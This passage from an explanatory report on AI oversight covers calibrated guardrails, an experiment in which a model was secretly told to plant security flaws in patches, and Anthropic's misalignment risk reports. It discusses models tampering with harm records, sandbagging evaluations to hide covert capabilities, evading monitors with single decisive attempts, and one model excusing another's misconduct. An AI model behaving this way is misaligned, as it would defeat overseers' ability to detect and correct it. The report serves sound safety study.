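Bengio and colleagues prove that the set keeps the true theory at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory).

To be 95% sure of keeping a hidden goal with a starting probability of 1%, the overseer therefore needs α below 0.05%. The overseer still has to supply a starting probability, but a minimum is enough. If they can defend only "at least 0.1%", they can set α below 0.005%. The guarantee doesn't cover theories missing from the list.

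It does hold if tests can't distinguish two theories. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system's records show harm. Their predictions match until somebody tampers with the records. Both theories stay in the set if α is small enough, so a guardrail that counts tampering as harm can block the first attempt.

The drawback is too much caution, because a theory that wrongly predicts harm can also stay in the set forever. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each setting of α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With values in between,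 it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game favoured averaging, because the program started with the right list of theories and the right prior, which an overseer facing ambiguity lacks. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to compute the probabilities for realistic systems, and how to stop a system from learning to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

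### Controlling the rate of harm without probabilities

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that needs no probabilities. The method adjusts a system's freedom according to how often things go wrong.

At each step, the main AI system proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe baseline, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers, which can be smaller AI models, also score every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The method then picks the action with the highest value of

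usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious the system is. After the action, λ changes by η × (loss − target), where η is a step size, the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and the target is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept. With η at 0.3 and a target of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful action, which is exactly a 5% rate.

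The guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. Above some level λ̄, the system always picks the baseline, so no harm occurs and λ can't rise much further. If λ starts at λ₀ and can't go above λ̄ + η, the average loss over n actions is at most

target + [(λ̄ − λ₀) ÷ η + 1] ÷ n.

If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the rate of harm could reach 16% over the first 100 actions but no more than 6.1% over the first 1,000. These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the baseline is safe, the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, and the losses become visible. If harm can take up to 1,000 actions to become visible, the limit over 10,000 actions rises by 10 percentage points.

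Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each. In about half the problems, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The overseers were ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw each patch and four random files from the project. The last column shows what a laboratory would achieve on average with no overseers if it chose randomly between the thorough patch and the baseline patch, using the thorough one just often enough to get the same share of flawed patches.

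| Target | Flawed patches used | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target or below it, as the theory predicts. But using the overseers instead of random choice added only about one to four solved problems out of 300, so they were not very good at telling flawed patches from sound ones. The guarantee limits how often harm occurs, but the amount of useful work that gets through depends on the quality of the overseers.

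The overseers were more useful in a text adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. With a target violation rate of 15%, the actual rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without oversight. A random mixture would have earned about 46. These results come from only ten runs of one game, and rewards varied a lot between runs.

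The method suits corner-cutting, which is frequent enough to count and mild enough to learn from. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A system that does harm once in 10,000 actions stays well within a 5% target, however bad that one action is.

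## Reporting the judgement and revising it

An overseer who has chosen an action has to explain it to people who took no part in the analysis, such as a board, a regulator or a customer. They need to know how confident the overseer is and what would change the decision. Anthropic has published judgements of this kind about its own models since October 2025.

### From "very low" to "low"

In the first, a trial run called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed how likely Claude Opus 4 was to take misaligned actions on its own that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. According to Bowman's (2025) *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the analysis took six months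 and drew on information from hundreds of people.

| Report | Main models assessed | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

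Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April wording. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessor that Anthropic put less weight on the good record of earlier models. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered these errors tolerable for this model, but thought the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

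In August the rating rose to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The central arguments had barely changed. In the claims Mowshowitz goes through, Anthropic concludes that its arguments support "very low" for the dangers they cover, but chooses "low" out of caution because uncertainty has increased.

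Growing uncertainty can justify a higher rating even if no argument changes, because doubt about an analysis usually raises the mean probability of harm. Suppose the probability of a hidden goal is 0.05% if the analysis is sound and 2% if it isn't. If a string of incidents raises the chance that the analysis is unsound from 2% to 20%, the mean probability rises from 0.09% to 0.44%, which is enough to rule out broad release in the running case.

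Mowshowitz also agrees with "low" because so much about the analysis is in doubt. He adds that the total risk could not be "very low" because it includes the risk from deliberately planted faults, which Anthropic rates as low.

### How the August report divides the harm

In its *Risk Report: August 2026*, published on its own site, Anthropic measures risk as the total catastrophic harm that it expects from misaligned behaviour after its safeguards have done what they can. It sets aside planted faults and any route to catastrophe outside its list of eight, and gives each a term of its own. The remaining harm comes from known faults, from unknown severe faults that appear across a wide range of inputs, and from unknown severe faults that appear only in particular contexts. Anthropic treats each of these as a product:

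probability that the fault exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

| | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known faults | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown faults across many inputs | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown faults in particular contexts | Low when combined with harm | (combined) | Low |

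Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition and useful only if somebody can estimate the factors. But it does show where each part of the case is weakest. Nobody disputes that known faults exist, so that row depends entirely on the harm being small and the safeguards working. The second row depends almost entirely on its first factor, the probability of an undiscovered, wide-ranging fault. If that probability were ten times higher than Anthropic thinks, the term would be ten times larger, and Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to help.

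To guard against the other two kinds of fault, Anthropic relies mostly on catching repeated attempts. It argues that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, that monitors would be watching during some attempts and catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. Monitors that catch 5% of attempts have a 92% chance of catching at least one of fifty, but only a 5% chance of catching a single decisive attempt. In April Anthropic said that the main risk from faults its training data would not reveal was rare misaligned actions that happen to coincide with a good opportunity.

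Mowshowitz objects to the argument from repetition for a different reason. Anthropic already detects and tolerates milder misbehaviour, so an early attempt at something worse might not stand out. A monitor helps only if the people who read its reports can tell serious misbehaviour from the milder kind.

### What rests on covert capabilities

Anthropic's first claim is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks it uses on them. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when they were unlikely to be caught.

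Many of the other claims have the form "we looked for this fault and did not find it", which is evidence only if looking would have revealed the fault. Suppose that checks would miss a hidden goal 5% of the time in a model without covert capabilities and 90% of the time in a model with them, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If the first claim, that the model lacks covert capabilities, is certainly true, a clean record multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 0.05. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is false, the multiplier is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135, so the odds of a hidden goal after a clean record are 2.7 times higher.

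Anthropic acknowledges four limitations. The first is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also accepts that many other claims would fail if it were wrong about this. The others are that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that faults tied to particular contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

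Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now and will become less true over time. He objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately perform badly on them to hide those capabilities. The tests still have some value, because a model needs considerable skill to fail convincingly at everything, and earlier models without that skill provide a baseline. But they are least reliable when a model has strong covert capabilities, which is the possibility they are meant to rule out.

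### Factors that fail together

Whether the model has covert capabilities affects several factors at once, so multiplying separate estimates of them understates the risk. For the unknown, wide-ranging faults, suppose there is a 90% chance that the model lacks covert capabilities.

| | Lacks covert capabilities (90%) | Has them (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fault | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% |
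| Share of harm that safeguards fail to stop | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Product | 0.01% | 1.8% | 0.189% |

An analyst who multiplies the two averages gets 0.29% × 18% = 0.052%. The correct figure is the average of the products, 0.189%, which is 3.6 times as high. Using only the more likely column gives 0.01%, about a nineteenth of the correct figure. The column with a 10% chance of being true contributes 95% of the total.

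Mowshowitz's disagreement with one of Anthropic's claims is an example of this. Anthropic thinks safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from an undiscovered, wide-ranging fault. He replies that such a fault would already have escaped detection, so the safeguards probably wouldn't have stopped it either.

Different kinds of evidence can also fail together, just as repeated audits can. In April Anthropic described its sources of evidence as "often independent". They included an alignment audit, early use inside the company, monitoring of training data and experience with earlier models. If each of these four independently missed a hidden goal 30% of the time, all four would miss it about 0.8% of the time. A 20% chance that the model can evade all of them raises that figure to about 20.6%. That month Anthropic also combined separate judgements of whether the model would attempt harm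 and whether an attempt would succeed, but it used the tests of covert capabilities in both.

An overseer can correct for this by finding the assumption that several pieces of evidence share, working out the result once with the assumption true and once with it false, and only then averaging the two results, weighted by how likely the assumption is. Publishing both results is better still, because a reader who doubts the assumption more can redo the average with different weights.

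### What outside reviewers could check

A second opinion adds most when the reviewer has seen something the first analyst hasn't. Bowman and colleagues commissioned two reviews of the pilot, one from Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from METR. Both teams saw evidence that was not in the pilot report. Both accepted the rating but questioned parts of the argument and evidence.

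METR then reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of the version it received on 3 March. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the February section, drew on passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Publishing reviews of both versions lets readers see what changed after the criticism.

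The outside review of the August misalignment section had a much narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't discover that a test didn't work as described. Their agreement should therefore count for much less than a second investigation would. Anthropic could also veto the review. It asked for no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication, but the veto still matters because readers never see a review that a company blocks. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

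Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, and Mowshowitz cites Claude's concern that the company might be training models to do well on its own measures. An objection from Claude deserves attention because a model hiding a goal would have little reason to raise it, but Claude's approval would be nearly worthless as evidence, since such a model would approve too.

Ratings that companies give themselves are hard to compare, because one company's "low" may not match another's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids this problem with a single outside assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

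### What a word leaves out

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

"Very low" has the same weakness, since it could reasonably describe all three of the following beliefs about a hidden goal. The last column gives the value, in the running case's units, of finding out which figure is right.

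| Belief | Most likely figure | Mean | Chance of being above 0.32% | Best release | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | Broad | 0 |
| 55% chance of 0.1%, 45% chance of 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.28% | 45% | Broad | 7.9 |
| 90% chance of 0.1%, 10% chance of 5% | 0.1% | 0.59% | 10% | Restricted | 18.5 |

The second and third overseers have the same most likely figure but should make different decisions about releasing the model. The third thinks the figure is less likely to be above the tipping point, but expects it to be much further above if it is. The release decision depends on the mean, and the spread determines how much more testing is worth doing, so a report that gives only one of them is of limited use.

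Risks described in words also can't be added up. Bowman and colleagues found several routes to sabotage with similarly low risk. If eight routes each had a 0.05% chance of leading to the full harm, their combined chance would be about 0.4%, which is above the tipping point even though each route is well below it.

It is also not always clear what a word measures. In February Anthropic explained in a footnote that a model that raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half would cause about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe risk itself. A 0.1% chance of such a model is a low probability, but the expected harm could still be large. Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its models add to what other developers already impose and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. These can differ greatly. For example, ten companies could each truthfully call their added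 risk low because the other nine are just as dangerous.

In the same report, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because it considers the risks low. Such a test compares magnitudes. If the benefits are 50 units, the work passes with an expected harm of 5 and fails with an expected harm of 500, and either figure could be the product of a low probability and a large harm.

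A range guards against false precision better than a word does. "Between 0.1% and 2%, and we would restrict the release above 0.32%" conveys more uncertainty than "very low" and is easier to act on. There is still a reasonable case for reporting risk in words. A published "0.3%" would suggest a precision that nobody has, and people would quote it without its conditions. Words can also rank risks, as "higher than for previous models" did in April. But Anthropic's policy already points towards numbers, since Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models.

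A correction by Anthropic (2026) shows how little separates the labels "low" and "very low". On 25 June the company amended the document that accompanied Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the alignment risk was "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in a later section. Seven weeks later it deliberately made the opposite change in wording.

### What a usable record contains

A record is usable if someone who disagrees with an entry can change it and see whether the decision changes. The record for the running case could fit on a page.

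| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted release, chosen over broad release and withholding |
| Hypotheses | Does what is intended, cuts corners, hides a goal, none of these |
| Probabilities | 90%, 9% and 1%, with 0.5% to 5% credible for a hidden goal; restriction survives a 5% share for "none of these" unless that objective would do more than 956 units of harm |
| Payoffs | All nine figures, who bears each harm, and the reasoning behind −10,000 |
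| Where the action changes | Broad release below a 0.32% chance of a hidden goal, withholding above about 10% |
| Evidence | Each result, its likelihood ratio, and any assumption it shares with others |
| Tests worth running | The audit, worth 11.55 units if it catches 80% of hidden goals and nothing if it catches under 65%, so measure that first |
| Events that reopen the decision | A flag from the audit, harm by any copy, new tools or permissions, a fixed review date |

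The entry on the probability at which the action would change is often the most useful to an outsider. If a regulator and a developer disagree about the chance of a hidden goal, they can use it to see whether they need to settle the disagreement.

The payoffs are the hardest entry to publish, because the company has to put a figure on harm to other people. A company that leaves them out still makes that judgement, since any release implies some limit on the harm it will accept.

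### Events that reopen the decision

The overseer can work out in advance how strong new evidence would have to be to change its decision. If it starts from a 1% probability of a hidden goal, evidence about eleven times as probable under a hidden goal as under the other hypotheses would justify withdrawing the model, and evidence less than about a third as probable would justify broad release. It helps to write down which events would qualify before they happen, because a team that has already released a model will find it easy to explain away an odd result. Anthropic's April report included a section on observations that could change the company's assessment.

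Each of the four limitations in the August report could become such an event. For example, a company worried about covert capabilities could test whether models can complete a forbidden side task under monitoring, and specify the success rate that would reopen the judgement. Without a specified rate, success could rise gradually without anyone being obliged to revisit the judgement.

Some of the most important reasons to revise a judgement are discoveries that an assumption behind it was never true. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed filters that block dangerous answers among its protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in those filters from May 2025 until April 2026. Recording the protections a rating depends on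 also lets people check them.

The misalignment rating had a similar gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by its models found three but missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The February report, which focused on the same model, came out before anyone at Anthropic knew about this incident.

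Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious, which is good evidence against further obvious break-ins. It is weaker evidence against subtler misconduct, because a Claude model might excuse another Claude model's misconduct for the same reasons that led to it.
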